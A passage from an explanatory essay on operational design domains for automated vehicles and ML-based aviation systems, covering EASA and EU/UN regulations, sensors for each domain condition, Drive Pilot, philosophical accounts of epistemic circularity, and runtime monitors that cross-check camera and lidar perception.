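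The constituent's ODD refines the conditions of the system. EASA adds this second description because the first lacks the detail that engineers need to design a model. They use the constituent's ODD to select, collect and prepare training data, and later to monitor the data that the model receives in operation. The conditional holds only if every situation that the vehicle's ODD allows gives the network an input that the network's own ODD allows. Suppose the motorway car may drive whenever visibility is at least 150 m, but its network needs the sun to be out of the frame. When the setting sun is in the frame, the car is still inside its ODD, but the network's ODD doesn't support "lane clear". The designers can restrict the car, improve the network, or make the software ignore the symbol at such times.

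EASA asks applicants to show that the ODD is complete, meaning that they have verified the system across all the relevant conditions it might meet. Stefani and colleagues (2026) see a fundamental gap between an ODD that is often just a list and a practical demonstration that tests have covered it. Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, add that developers get no further guidance on how to define either domain, and propose a tabular language for both. In the 2024 issue of its guidance, EASA announced that it would initially accept supervised learning only in components with no items at the most critical assurance levels, because experience with the guidance was still limited.

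The rules are still developing. In November 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) also opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until August, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. EASA (2026) describes AI assurance, in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities, as evidence that a system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". This is close to the conditional, but it applies to the function of the whole system. The same kind of claim about a single output still has to come from the constituent's ODD.

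*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) bases the ODD on the data that a model can receive, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from traffic scenarios. It sets out the dimensions along which to define each parameter, and sorts the data that a model may encounter in operation into categories by their effect on the model and the surrounding system. These categories then inform the requirements for the model and the architecture of the system.

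*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi et al., 2024) translates conditions on the flight into properties of the image, using the example of runway detection during a landing approach. As an illustration, suppose a camera spreads 60° over 2,000 pixels. A runway 45 m wide takes up about 0.86° of the view from 3 km away, or some 29 pixels, and about 14 pixels from 6 km. "At most 3 km from the runway" then becomes "at least 29 pixels wide", which is closer to what determines whether a network can detect the runway. A program can check this condition for every labelled image in a training set. In flight there are no labels, so the system would have to measure the runway's width in the same image in which the network has yet to detect the runway.

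## How a vehicle can know each condition of its domain

The motorway car can compare its surroundings with its ODD only if something supplies the values, such as a visibility of 90 m in the fog. EU law requires vehicles that drive themselves without supervision to obtain these values. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for their type approval, the certification that a vehicle model needs before it goes on sale. The rules cover vehicles that work in a predefined area, hub-to-hub services on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. They would apply to the motorway car if, for example, it carried passengers between two airports with nobody at the wheel.

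### What the law requires

Under section 3 of Annex II, the driving system "shall recognise its ODD conditions and boundaries of the ODD". It has to determine whether the conditions for activation hold, detect and respond when one of them stops holding, and anticipate exits. At a boundary it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The manufacturer sets the conditions and boundaries, but those that the system has to recognise include:

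- precipitation (rain and snow)
- time of day
- light intensity, including when lighting devices are in use
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category, such as the number of lanes and whether they are separated
- geographical area, where applicable

The word "include" leaves the list open. The list covers three of the motorway car's five conditions in some form: road type, daylight and visibility. It doesn't mention pedestrians or the state of the road surface, although packed snow more than doubles the car's stopping distance. Pedestrians appear instead in section 1 of the annex, with roadworks and police officers, among the objects and events that a system might have to detect and respond to inside its ODD.

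Like ISO 34503, section 3 does not specify how accurate the values must be. It contains no figure for how closely a vehicle must measure visibility or how soon it must detect rain. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers no guidance on this section, and neither does the addendum on testing and ODDs, which has the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025). According to the addendum, the manufacturer chooses how to define the ODD and has to justify the choice to the approval authority. If the manufacturer later adds a location, the approval needs an amendment and possibly more tests.

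Other parts of the regulation make up for some of this. The approval authority must check critical scenarios, such as a vehicle reaching the boundary of its ODD. The manufacturer must also show that perception copes with faulty sensor data and bad weather. So in practice, the manufacturer and the authority settle the necessary accuracy case by case.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add technical specifications for valet parking. It did not change Annex II, so the duties and the seven conditions still apply.

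UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 now cover similar topics for a wider range of vehicles, including Level 3 cars. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted on them in June 2026, on the 24th according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTRs as non-binding templates that each country, including the United States and China, can choose whether to implement.

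The two instruments rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case (a structured argument with evidence) than on fixed tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft GTR required manufacturers to describe the ODD in terms of geographic limits, road characteristics, weather and lighting, and key dynamic elements such as other road users. A general clause also required the system to detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the safety case should also cover dependencies between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. ISO's lower speed limit in rain is a dependency of this kind.

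The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US auto industry, supports a clear ODD description but sees no obvious benefit in regulatory requirements more specific than ISO 34503. It argues that manufacturers already have a reason to be precise, because a loosely defined ODD gives them more to validate.

Officials are still drafting the guidance on how to apply the two texts. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" for operation outside the ODD. It also uses "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS", consistent with SAE International's rule that each feature has its own ODD. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, adds an "available" state to a diagram of operating modes, in which no feature is driving but the system may already be determining whether the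 vehicle is in the ODD. WP.29 could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The description of the ODD is also on the work list for the second phase of the regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so this part of the rules may change again.

Rules for supervised driving are more lenient. The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems allows for a system failing to recognise certain environmental conditions, because the driver is always in control. A vehicle without a driver needs a source of information about every condition of its domain.

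### Time, place and type of road

**Time of day** is the easiest condition to know. A satellite navigation receiver obtains the time along with its position, and a quartz clock, which typically drifts by a second or two a day, keeps time when reception is lost. Software can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and location, so a developer can define "day" exactly, for example as the time when the sun is above the horizon. Most errors are simple mistakes, such as a wrong time zone. But a clock only indicates when it should be light outside, so it can't be used to detect darkness in a tunnel.

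A car can also use the sun's position to predict when low sunlight will glare into its cameras, which the EU regulation names as an example of a critical scenario. Suppose the car is heading west at a compass bearing of 265°, the sun stands at 258° and 8° above the horizon, and the camera covers 30° to either side of straight ahead. The sun is 7° to the left of the camera's axis and probably in the picture. If a cloud or a hill hides it, the calculation errs on the side of caution by predicting glare that isn't there.

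A vehicle checks its **geographical area** by comparing its position with a map. A satellite navigation receiver measures how long signals from at least four satellites take to arrive, then solves for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A timing error of ten billionths of a second changes a measured distance by about 3 m. Under an open sky, an ordinary receiver is usually accurate to within a few metres. Between tall buildings, reflected signals take a longer path and can shift the position by tens of metres. Tunnels block the signals, so the car has to extrapolate from its wheel speeds and motion sensors, with an error that grows as it drives. An attacker can also jam or imitate the signals.

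Software then checks whether the position lies within the permitted area. If the position may be wrong by up to 10 m, the developer can shrink the area the software checks by 10 m on every side, so that a car whose computed position is inside the smaller area is actually inside the permitted one. The EU's new rules for valet parking cover the opposite error, where a vehicle only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a temporary positioning error. Once the vehicle is confirmed to be inside, it may continue its trip immediately. This prevents needless stops, but it doesn't help when a car has left the area and its computed position is still inside.

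None of this requires learned perception, but many automated vehicles refine their position estimate to within centimetres by matching landmarks from cameras or laser scanners against a detailed map. If a neural network finds the landmarks, its errors can affect that estimate.

**Road category** comes from the same map, once software has worked out which road the car is on. The NDS Association, an industry body that promotes its own map format, presents map data as a way to keep automated vehicles within their operational boundaries. The software's typical mistake is picking the wrong road. A service road may run 12 m from the motorway, or one road may pass directly above another, so an error of a few metres can change the road type. The car's heading and recent route resolve most of these cases. It is harder to notice that a map is outdated. During roadworks, for example, both directions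 of traffic may share one carriageway of a motorway while the map still shows them as separated.

### Light, rain and fog

A vehicle can measure **light intensity** with only a photodiode, which produces a current proportional to the light falling on it. Many cars have one behind the windscreen to switch on the headlamps. Dirt or the shadow of a bridge can lower the reading, and a bright street lamp can raise it. Because the sensor gives a single reading for the light at the car, it cannot distinguish uniform daylight from a low sun straight ahead or detect a dark tunnel 100 m away.

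The EU's phrase "including when lighting devices are used" adds a complication, because headlamps light the road but not the sensor. The car can check electrically that the lamps are on, but a headlamp covered in mud still draws its normal current while leaving the road dark.

**Precipitation** has a dedicated sensor too. A common type shines infrared light into the windscreen from inside at an angle of about 45°. Light inside glass reflects completely off the outer surface if it strikes at more than a critical angle, which depends on the refractive indices of the glass (about 1.52) and of whatever lies outside it:

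- with air outside, arcsin(1 / 1.52) ≈ 41°
- with water outside, arcsin(1.33 / 1.52) ≈ 61°

At 45° the light reflects completely off dry glass, but some of it escapes wherever there is a drop, so the detector receives less light when the glass is wetter.

A windscreen rain sensor works without learned perception, but it measures water on a few square centimetres of glass, whereas an ODD limits rainfall in millimetres per hour. Spray from a lorry registers as rain, and dry snow may barely wet the glass. The reading also depends on the car's speed. If drops fall at 6 m/s onto a windscreen sloped at 30° to the horizontal, a car driving at 30 m/s collects about four times as much water per second as a parked one, ignoring airflow around the car. Software has to correct for this before it can compare the reading with a limit such as ISO's 2.5 mm per hour.

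A weather service can provide rainfall directly in the right unit, but its radar measures drops high above the road and averages them over an area that may be a kilometre wide. The radar also updates every few minutes, and the motorway car covers 9 km in five minutes.

The road also stays wet after rain stops, which affects braking. Some cars have a microphone in the wheel arch that picks up the sound of spray. It works only when the car is moving through water, so it cannot detect a sheet of ice that looks dry. Other sensors shine infrared light onto the road and distinguish water from ice by how much of each wavelength the surface reflects.

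**Fog** is the hardest of the weather conditions to measure, because what matters is the air along a stretch of road and not only the air at the car. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. If fog removes a constant fraction of the light per metre, the share left after a distance R is

T = exp(−3R / V)

A laser scanner, or lidar, emits pulses and times their echoes. The light travels to the obstacle and back, so if fog weakens the laser about as much as visible light, the share that remains is exp(−6R / V), where R is the distance to the obstacle and V is the visibility. For an obstacle 150 m away, that share is about 10% at 14:00, when visibility is 400 m. At 14:20, when fog has reduced visibility to 90 m, it is exp(−10), or about one part in 22,000.

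The echo from the obstacle is then probably too weak to detect, and the lidar's output for that direction may look the same as for an empty road. The lack of an echo from 150 m is therefore poor evidence for either fog or a clear lane. Fog droplets in the first few metres also produce echoes, and software can estimate visibility from their strength with a physical formula, without a neural network. However, exhaust and spray produce similar echoes, and the estimate applies only to the air close to the car, so a fog bank that begins 300 m ahead doesn't affect it.

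A camera can detect fog at a distance. Fog reduces an object's contrast more the farther away the object is, so an algorithm can estimate visibility from how faint distant objects appear. But this method needs objects at known distances, and an empty road at dawn has few. Developers can instead train a network to recognise fog from the whole image, but the result then depends on learned perception.

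### Markings and the seven conditions together

**Road and lane markings** are the only one of the seven conditions whose current state is very hard to establish without perceiving the road scene. A map can show that a motorway has lane lines, but not that snow covers them today. Cameras are the main source, and neural networks usually interpret the images. Lidar can help, because road paint often contains glass beads that reflect light back towards its source. Rule-based software can avoid learned perception by searching for bright stripes with parallel edges, but it too can mistake tar seams shining in low sun, or half-erased lines from old roadworks, for current markings.

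Detecting the wrong line with high confidence is more dangerous than detecting none. If the software finds no lines, either the paint has worn away or the detector has failed, and in both cases the car has reason to treat the condition as unmet.

| Condition | Main sources | Typical error | Learned perception needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Clock, satellite time | Indicates when it should be light, not whether it is | No |
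| Geographical area | Satellite position and map | Reflected or blocked signals | No, unless the car matches landmarks with a network |
| Road category | Satellite position and map | Neighbouring road, stale map | No, but a camera can help to confirm it |
| Light intensity | Photodiode | Misses glare and darkness further ahead | No |
| Precipitation | Windscreen sensor, weather service | Spray, dry snow; coarse or late radar data | No |
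| Fog and mist | Lidar, camera, roadside sensor | Covers only nearby air, or needs visible objects | Not always; often for cameras |
| Road and lane markings | Camera, lidar | Old lines, tar seams, snow | Usually |

A "no" in the last column means only that a source without learned perception exists. The source may not be accurate enough, or may not measure what affects the network. The column also doesn't show whether such sources together can support a judgement about the network's own output.

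### Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was one of the few Level 3 systems that private customers could buy, and the company chose an ODD for it that simple sensors could largely monitor. German authorities approved the system in December 2021 under UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, which the European Commission treats separately from its own rules for fully automated vehicles. Mercedes-Benz began selling it in Germany in the S-Class and EQS in May 2022.

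Drive Pilot at first worked at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic on about 13,000 km of suitable German motorway. In the United States, where Nevada and California allowed it in 2023, the limit was 40 mph. Mercedes-Benz's published conditions for American customers also included clear lane markings, daylight, clear weather and no construction zone. The driver had to stay visible to a camera in the car and be ready to take over.

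The car already had cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors for its assistance functions. For Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz added a lidar, a camera in the rear window, microphones to detect emergency vehicles, and a wetness sensor in the wheel well. A precise positioning system and a detailed digital map showed whether the car was on an approved stretch of road. The map also included reports, received from a data centre, of events such as accidents and roadworks.

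Most of the published conditions match a source in the table. The map and the satellite position covered road type and area, and a clock and a light sensor can establish daylight. The wetness sensor was useful because it gave evidence of rain and a wet road independent of images. The car needed its cameras and lidar, supplemented by the map, to detect lane markings and construction zones. The requirement for dense, slow traffic made it easier to find the lane, since a car in front gives a second clue to where the lane runs.

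In December 2024 German authorities approved a version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for speeds up to 95 km/h, which could follow another vehicle in the right-hand lane. *Handelsblatt* reported in January 2026 that the company would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised flagship, the S-Class, after weak demand and high costs, and concentrate on a Level 2 system, which needs much less ODD sensing.

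### Values from outside the vehicle

A car can measure the air around it but not the air 2 km ahead, where a road operator might have a sensor. TM4CAD, a research project for the Conference of European Directors of Roads, proposed that road operators, traffic centres, weather services and other vehicles share the current values of ODD attributes with automated vehicles. It called this distributed ODD attribute value awareness. The vehicle would combine these values with its own measurements and still decide for itself whether it was inside its ODD, so the operator doesn't need to know the ODD, which manufacturers may prefer to keep confidential.

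For fog, the outside source would typically be a roadside visibility sensor. It shines infrared light through a small volume of air and directly measures how much of it the droplets scatter sideways into a detector. An operator can calibrate the sensor regularly, which is hard to do for sensors on thousands of private cars.

Delay is one weakness. If the sensor averages over one minute and a traffic centre publishes new values every five, a value can be six minutes old when the car receives it. In that time, a fog bank drifting along the road at 3 m/s moves more than 1 km. The value is still useful as a warning, but it cannot establish that the current visibility at the car's position is 150 m. Each message therefore needs a time, a place and an indication of how long the value remains usable.

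Coverage is often worse. If sensors stand 20 km apart and a fog bank covers 500 m of road, the chance that a randomly placed bank includes a sensor is 500 / 20,000, or 2.5%. Fog is more common in valleys and near rivers, so operators can improve the odds by placing sensors there. Even then, a road may have no fog report only because it has no sensor, so the message format has to distinguish "no fog" from "no measurement".

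The remaining problem is whether the vehicle can trust the information it receives. A digital signature can prove that a message came from the road operator, but not that the operator's sensor was clean. A message from another car may depend on a camera and a network much like the receiving car's, so both cars may fail in the same lighting. Under the EU's valet parking rules, if a parking feature relies on outside information, that information must be available, compatible and secure during operation. The manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance, whoever runs the equipment. For fully automated vehicles in general, the manufacturer's safety analysis must cover problems with off-board infrastructure and loss of connectivity, according to the regulation's text in Ciuffo and colleagues.

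A cautious design would use outside values only to restrict automated driving. A report of fog would be a reason to end automated driving, but a report of clear air would not overrule the car's own sensors. False or outdated warnings would then cause unnecessary stops, while a missing warning would leave the car with the same information as before. The drawback is that outside values could not substitute for measurements the car is unable to make itself.

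### Roadworks, worn lines and police officers

Some conditions have no suitable sensor, and neither a map nor a clock can supply them, because they depend on what people have done at a particular place in the last few hours or seconds.

An operator can publish that roadworks will occupy kilometres 41 to 43 from Monday at 9 am, but crews may start late, finish early or leave their cones behind. A mowing crew moves along the road all day. Some crews have warning trailers that transmit their position, but a missing signal doesn't show that the road is free of works, because the transmitter may be off. If an ODD excludes roadworks, the car must establish that there are none on the whole stretch ahead. To do this, it has to recognise cones, barriers, workers and temporary lines, which in Germany are yellow and override the white ones. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, lists work zones among the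 possible chapters of its updated voluntary guidance on automated driving, which is open for comment until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Worn markings pose a different difficulty because paint fades gradually. A survey vehicle can measure how strongly the lines reflect light, and an operator can share the result. But the survey may be months old, and a camera also needs contrast between the paint and the road. White paint on pale concrete may reflect well and still have too little contrast at noon. An ODD that requires "clear" lines requires them to be clear enough for this car's perception, and measuring the paint alone can't show whether they are.

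A vehicle that detects someone directing traffic still has to recognise that the person is a police officer and not a pedestrian in a bright jacket, interpret the gesture, and determine whether it is meant for that vehicle or the one behind it. The EU regulation requires vehicles to interact safely with officers, and the draft GTR quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation would keep a vehicle stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". An officer can arrive at a junction and start directing traffic within a minute, long before any map is updated.

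The officer also creates a problem for the verifier's proof that better sensing cannot fix. Suppose the specification requires the car to stop whenever "light is red" is true, and an officer waves it through a red light. The symbol is correct, and a car that stays stopped satisfies the specification but disobeys the officer. The designers have to add a symbol for the officer's instruction or exclude from the ODD any junction where an officer directs traffic, and either way the car must recognise the officer.

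## Whether membership can be judged without the perception it is meant to support

The motorway car would probably check its pedestrian condition with the same camera and network that produce "lane clear", which looks circular. Written out as an argument, the problem has four premises:

1. Software may treat "lane clear" as a fact only while the car is inside its ODD.
2. Something must therefore establish, during the drive, that the car is inside.
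3. Only perception can establish some of the ODD's conditions.
4. Perception is itself reliable only under certain conditions.

If the pedestrian check is reliable only inside the ODD, using it to establish that the car is inside is circular, because its output cannot be trusted until that is already known. If the check needs other conditions, such as a clean lens and enough light, these have to be established too. If perception has to establish them, it has conditions of its own, which leads to a regress. The regress ends only at a condition that the car can establish without perception, or at one that nobody establishes.

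The argument does not show that the car is outside its ODD or that "lane clear" is false. At 14:00, in clear air, all five conditions hold and the symbol may well be true, whether or not anything has established that it is. The car can also detect many exits from the ODD, because a single failed condition is enough for an exit. A fog sensor alone can detect the exit at 14:20, but establishing that the car is inside the ODD requires establishing all five conditions.

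A single cause can make both the perception output and the judgement of membership wrong. Suppose a lorry has broken down 120 m ahead in the fog. Because the image is washed out, the network fails to detect the lorry and the software outputs "lane clear". The same image leads the software to estimate the visibility at 200 m, so the monitor returns "inside" even though the lane is blocked.

### The necktie shop

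Philosophers have long studied the same problem in people. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars imagines John, who works in a necktie shop and has only ever looked at things in standard conditions until the shop gets electric lighting. John offers a customer a tie he thinks is green, but the customer takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. He first wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties. Later he learns to say that the tie "looks green" in the shop, and to infer that it is blue.

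Sellars concludes that telling colours by looking involves knowing which circumstances to look in. He admits that this seems circular, because people can hardly tell what the circumstances are without noticing how things look, including their colours. It then seems that nobody could acquire a first colour concept without already having others. He answers that such concepts come as a set. A child picks up habits of response one at a time, but has the concept of green only once many related concepts are in place.

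People may acquire concepts that way, but it is little help to a car. A network that outputs "daylight", "good visibility" and "no pedestrian" together can be wrong about all three, even if they are consistent with one another.

Sellars's reply to a second regress is more useful. On his view, John's report "this is green" expresses knowledge only if John knows that such reports are reliable in standard conditions. That knowledge seems to need earlier observations, which would need earlier knowledge of reliability, and so on. Sellars answers that John has to be able to cite the earlier facts now, but need not have known them at the time.

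Developers can similarly record drives with an untested network and have people label the recordings afterwards using better instruments. They can then use the labels to determine how reliable the network is in the recorded conditions, even though nobody could have trusted its outputs during the drives.

This answers the general question of reliability, but not whether the light is standard at this moment. John settles that by taking the tie outside. He can tell in other ways that he is standing in the street, so he doesn't work out the lighting from the colour of the tie.

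### Checking a source against its own outputs

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) considers the obvious way to show that sense perception is reliable, which is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. Suppose someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second person can check by looking out of the window or examining a photograph. An instrument could read the photograph instead, but eventually someone has to look at something. A finding that 97% of the beliefs were true would therefore already rely on perception.

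Alston calls this epistemic circularity. Unlike in a logical circle, the conclusion is not one of the premises, but anyone who accepts the premises already relies on it in practice. In a footnote he adds that one would also have to tell whether the situation was normal, but he sets this aside because it would only raise more difficulties of the same sort. For an ODD, the main question is whether one can tell that the situation is normal.

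Alston holds that the track record can justify trust in perception, even though the argument is circular, if a perceptual belief is justified whenever it arises from experience in the usual way and there is no reason to doubt it. Anyone who first requires a justified belief that perception is reliable must also require a justified belief that each further condition is met, without end. To stop this regress, some condition must be enough simply because it is met, and Alston asks why the first one should not be.

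He concedes that the circular argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts perception, and that it cannot provide "full reflective" justification, in which every premise has itself been justified by argument.

These limits matter to a manufacturer because the authority that approves its vehicles has to take the doubter's position. But Alston is writing about what he calls basic sources, whose reliability nobody can support without relying on the source itself. A neural network is not a basic source. Engineers can't check human perception without using it, but they can check the network on a test track by comparing its distances with surveyed ones. The difficulty returns on the public road, where there are no surveyed distances for comparison.

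Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells a case from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel that is closer to engineering. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. Each day she reads the gauge, believes the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and notes that the reading matches the level in the tank. After many days of matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her reasoning is flawed because she never checked the tank. Epistemologists call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

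In Cohen's version (*Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, 2010), a person tests their colour vision by looking at coloured cards. When a card looks red, they conclude that it is red, and therefore that their colour vision worked. Cohen points out that the person knows before the first card that every trial will come out this way, so the result confirms nothing.

Vogel proposed that nobody can justify believing that a rule is reliable by applying that rule, either to the conclusion or to anything that supports it. Cohen objects that this ban goes further than Vogel intended. "This card is red" is one of the beliefs that support the conclusion, so the ban implies that looking at the card never justified even that belief. Cohen thinks the mistake occurs well before the final tally, as soon as the person concludes from one card that their colour vision worked.

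That matters for an ODD because a monitor has to judge the present moment, not a long-run average. *Frictional Coherentism* (Wright 2011) likewise states the problem for a source's safe operation on a single occasion as well as for its general reliability. A car repeats Roxanne's mistake in one step if it estimates from one camera image that visibility is 200 m and then infers that its camera is working well in that visibility.

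Engineers can use Titelbaum's diagnosis of "no-lose" investigations. An investigation is no-lose if the investigator lacks justification for a claim beforehand, knows that the investigation will not justify the opposite, and knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. He holds that a correct theory of justification cannot allow such investigations, except in a few special cases, such as those involving memory loss.

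Developers can test a monitor for the same fault by checking whether it ever returned "outside" on recordings in which the car was outside its ODD and perception was wrong. If it never did, a result of "inside" is not evidence that the car is inside its ODD.

People usually say that Roxanne needs an independent check, such as a dipstick in the tank, but Titelbaum complains that they rarely explain what would make the dipstick independent.

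### Conditions that merely hold

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, rejected the demand that a receiver establish the conditions of its source. As Jaeger (2004) describes this kind of theory, a person knows that something is so if they believe it and the belief has the right connection to the information that it is so. Nothing requires them to know that the connection is in order. For Dretske, a signal carries the information that s is F when

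P(s is F | signal) = 1

given what the receiver already knows about s, where without the signal the probability would be below 1. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door as long as the wiring is sound. The person inside needn't have inspected the wiring, which is one of the "channel conditions" that have only to hold.

On this view, the second premise is false as a claim about knowledge. At 14:00 the car receives real information about its lane, whether or not it has a monitor. The mathematics strictly requires probability 1, which a symbol that is wrong once in a million frames does not reach, but a tolerant reader could accept "nearly 1".

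If the car merely happened to be in clear air, and nothing in it responds when the fog arrives at 14:20, the software continues to output "lane clear" and the car drives on. Leaving the operational design domain has to trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the car needs a signal that changes when the visibility does. An observer could say afterwards that the symbol had stopped carrying information, but that would be too late to help the passengers.

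Dretske's account allows for this, because he counted a background condition as a channel condition only if it was stable, with no real possibility of being otherwise. Visibility on a motorway doesn't qualify, because it can fall from 400 m to 90 m in twenty minutes, but the stiffness of the camera's bracket probably does. The account gives no fixed rule for deciding which possibilities are real, so an engineer has to rely on failure rates.

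This also suggests an answer to Alston's question of why the regress should not stop at the outset. It has to stop somewhere, but the designer can choose where. "The air is clear" is a bad place to stop, because it often becomes false without warning. "The fog sensor works" is better if a technician tested the sensor that morning. The sensor depends on conditions that must still simply hold, but they fail less often and a person can check them in advance.

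### Independent channels, easier questions and fences

The most direct solution is to judge membership through an independent channel, a source that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the perception it checks. A clock can indicate daylight and a roadside sensor can detect fog, so the third premise is false for these conditions. But such a source often measures something slightly different from what the network needs. The most relevant instrument for judging whether lane markings are clear enough for a particular camera is that camera.

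A designer can also keep the camera and use it to answer an easier question, such as whether there is fog. If a camera spreads a 60° field of view evenly over 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall covers only about 6 by 22 pixels at 150 m, and may step into the road at any moment. Fog lowers the contrast of most of the picture and usually lasts for minutes, so software can combine millions of pixels from many frames. It may therefore detect fog reliably in conditions where it cannot reliably detect a pedestrian. If each check works in a wider range of conditions than the one it supports, the regress leads towards checks whose required conditions almost always hold.

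However, the range is not necessarily wider. A low sun that washes out the picture or a smear on the lens can defeat both checks. Averaging over frames also takes time, and in two seconds the car travels 60 m, perhaps into the fog bank. Even a correct "no fog" rules out only one reason the network might miss a pedestrian.

People can ensure or check some conditions before the vehicle sets out. The operator of a fenced-off port can keep pedestrians out with gates and passes, run the lorries only by day, and cancel the schedule if the morning forecast is bad. A lorry there needs its position and the time, but doesn't have to establish by camera that the yard is free of pedestrians. In aviation, *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, by Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, describes an unmanned aircraft with a complex, uncertified route planner. Separate monitors, including a geofence around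 no-fly zones, checked the planner's behaviour and could prompt a higher-level module to switch to a backup.

A geofence establishes where the vehicle is, but not what else is there. On a closed site, the perimeter fence can have a hole, and a visitor can get out of a car in the wrong place. An operator who relies on guards and inspectors to catch these problems has moved the task of perception to them, and needs evidence that they do it reliably. On a public motorway, no gate keeps stranded drivers off the road, and the operator can avoid fog only by cancelling many trips that would have been safe.

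### Tests that err towards stopping

Using perception to judge domain membership is circular, and this does most harm when a perception failure produces the same output as safe conditions. "No pedestrian detected" is the correct output for an empty road, but it is also the likely output when the camera is blinded. Designers can address this by requiring positive evidence that the vehicle is inside the domain and treating the absence of that evidence as an exit from it.

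The car could use landmarks to check visibility. Suppose the map shows a sign gantry every 500 m. When the car is 160 m from one, the software checks whether the camera picture contains the gantry. If it does, enough light is reaching the camera from beyond 150 m. If fog hides the gantry, dirt covers the lens or the detector has failed, the check fails and the car begins to stop without first identifying the cause.

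The test errs towards stopping only if the detector doesn't report gantries that aren't there. A network that has learned that gantries appear at regular intervals may report one where there is none. A designer could check for this by having the software look for gantries at places where the map has none, and treat any detection there as a fault. The test could then at least contradict the perception system, which Roxanne's procedure had no way to do.

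The pedestrian condition is harder to judge, because the car can't detect an absence. The best positive evidence it can get is an unbroken view of bare road for the whole 150 m. In the image from a camera mounted 1.5 m above the road, with the same resolution as before, the stretch from 140 to 150 m is little more than one pixel high. A test that required a clear view of that stretch would fail much of the time.

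All such tests cause some unnecessary stops. If the detector misses one visible gantry in 1,000, the car begins a needless stop every 500 km on average, or about every four and a half hours at 108 km/h. The software could wait for two misses in a row, which would be far rarer if the misses were unrelated, but a tall lorry in front can hide both gantries. Waiting would also delay a necessary stop by 17 seconds. Stopping is not always safe either. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) notes that a vehicle at high speed on a highway may have no safe state within immediate reach.

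### Agreement between sensors

Aslam and colleagues, at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, compare two perception systems while the vehicle operates. One uses a camera and the other a lidar, and each produces a list of objects with their type, size and distance. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It calculates a region of interest around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle and other values.
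2. It removes objects outside that region from both lists, and objects whose timestamps are too old.
3. It compares the remaining objects, and counts two as a match if their attributes differ by less than set thresholds.
4. It returns "consistent" if the objects match or if both lists are empty, and "inconsistent" if an object has no match.

The monitor tests the perception outputs directly instead of evaluating the ODD, so there is no need to establish every condition under which those outputs would be reliable.

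The researchers tested the monitor on a one-eighth-scale model car, with a wooden dummy as the pedestrian. When only the lidar system detected the dummy, the monitor returned "inconsistent" if the dummy stood inside the region of interest and "consistent" if it stood outside. When both systems detected a traffic light inside the region, it returned "consistent". All three results were correct. But the car and the objects were stationary, and three arrangements in a laboratory can't show how often the monitor would miss an error on a road.

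The monitor's weak point is that it returns "consistent" when both lists are empty. This happens on an empty road, and also when fog hides the broken-down lorry from the camera and absorbs the lidar's pulses. The rule is hard to avoid, because a monitor that rejected two empty lists would stop the car on every empty road. But it makes agreement between the sensors weakest as evidence for a symbol like "lane clear", which depends on detecting nothing.

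The two systems were also more alike than their names suggest. Both used the same type of neural network, YOLO Nano, to detect objects in two dimensions. Both then took distances from the lidar device, so an error in those distances could affect both lists in the same way, and the comparison could miss it. When the lists disagree, the monitor can't determine which is wrong. Aslam and colleagues leave the vehicle's reaction to later work.

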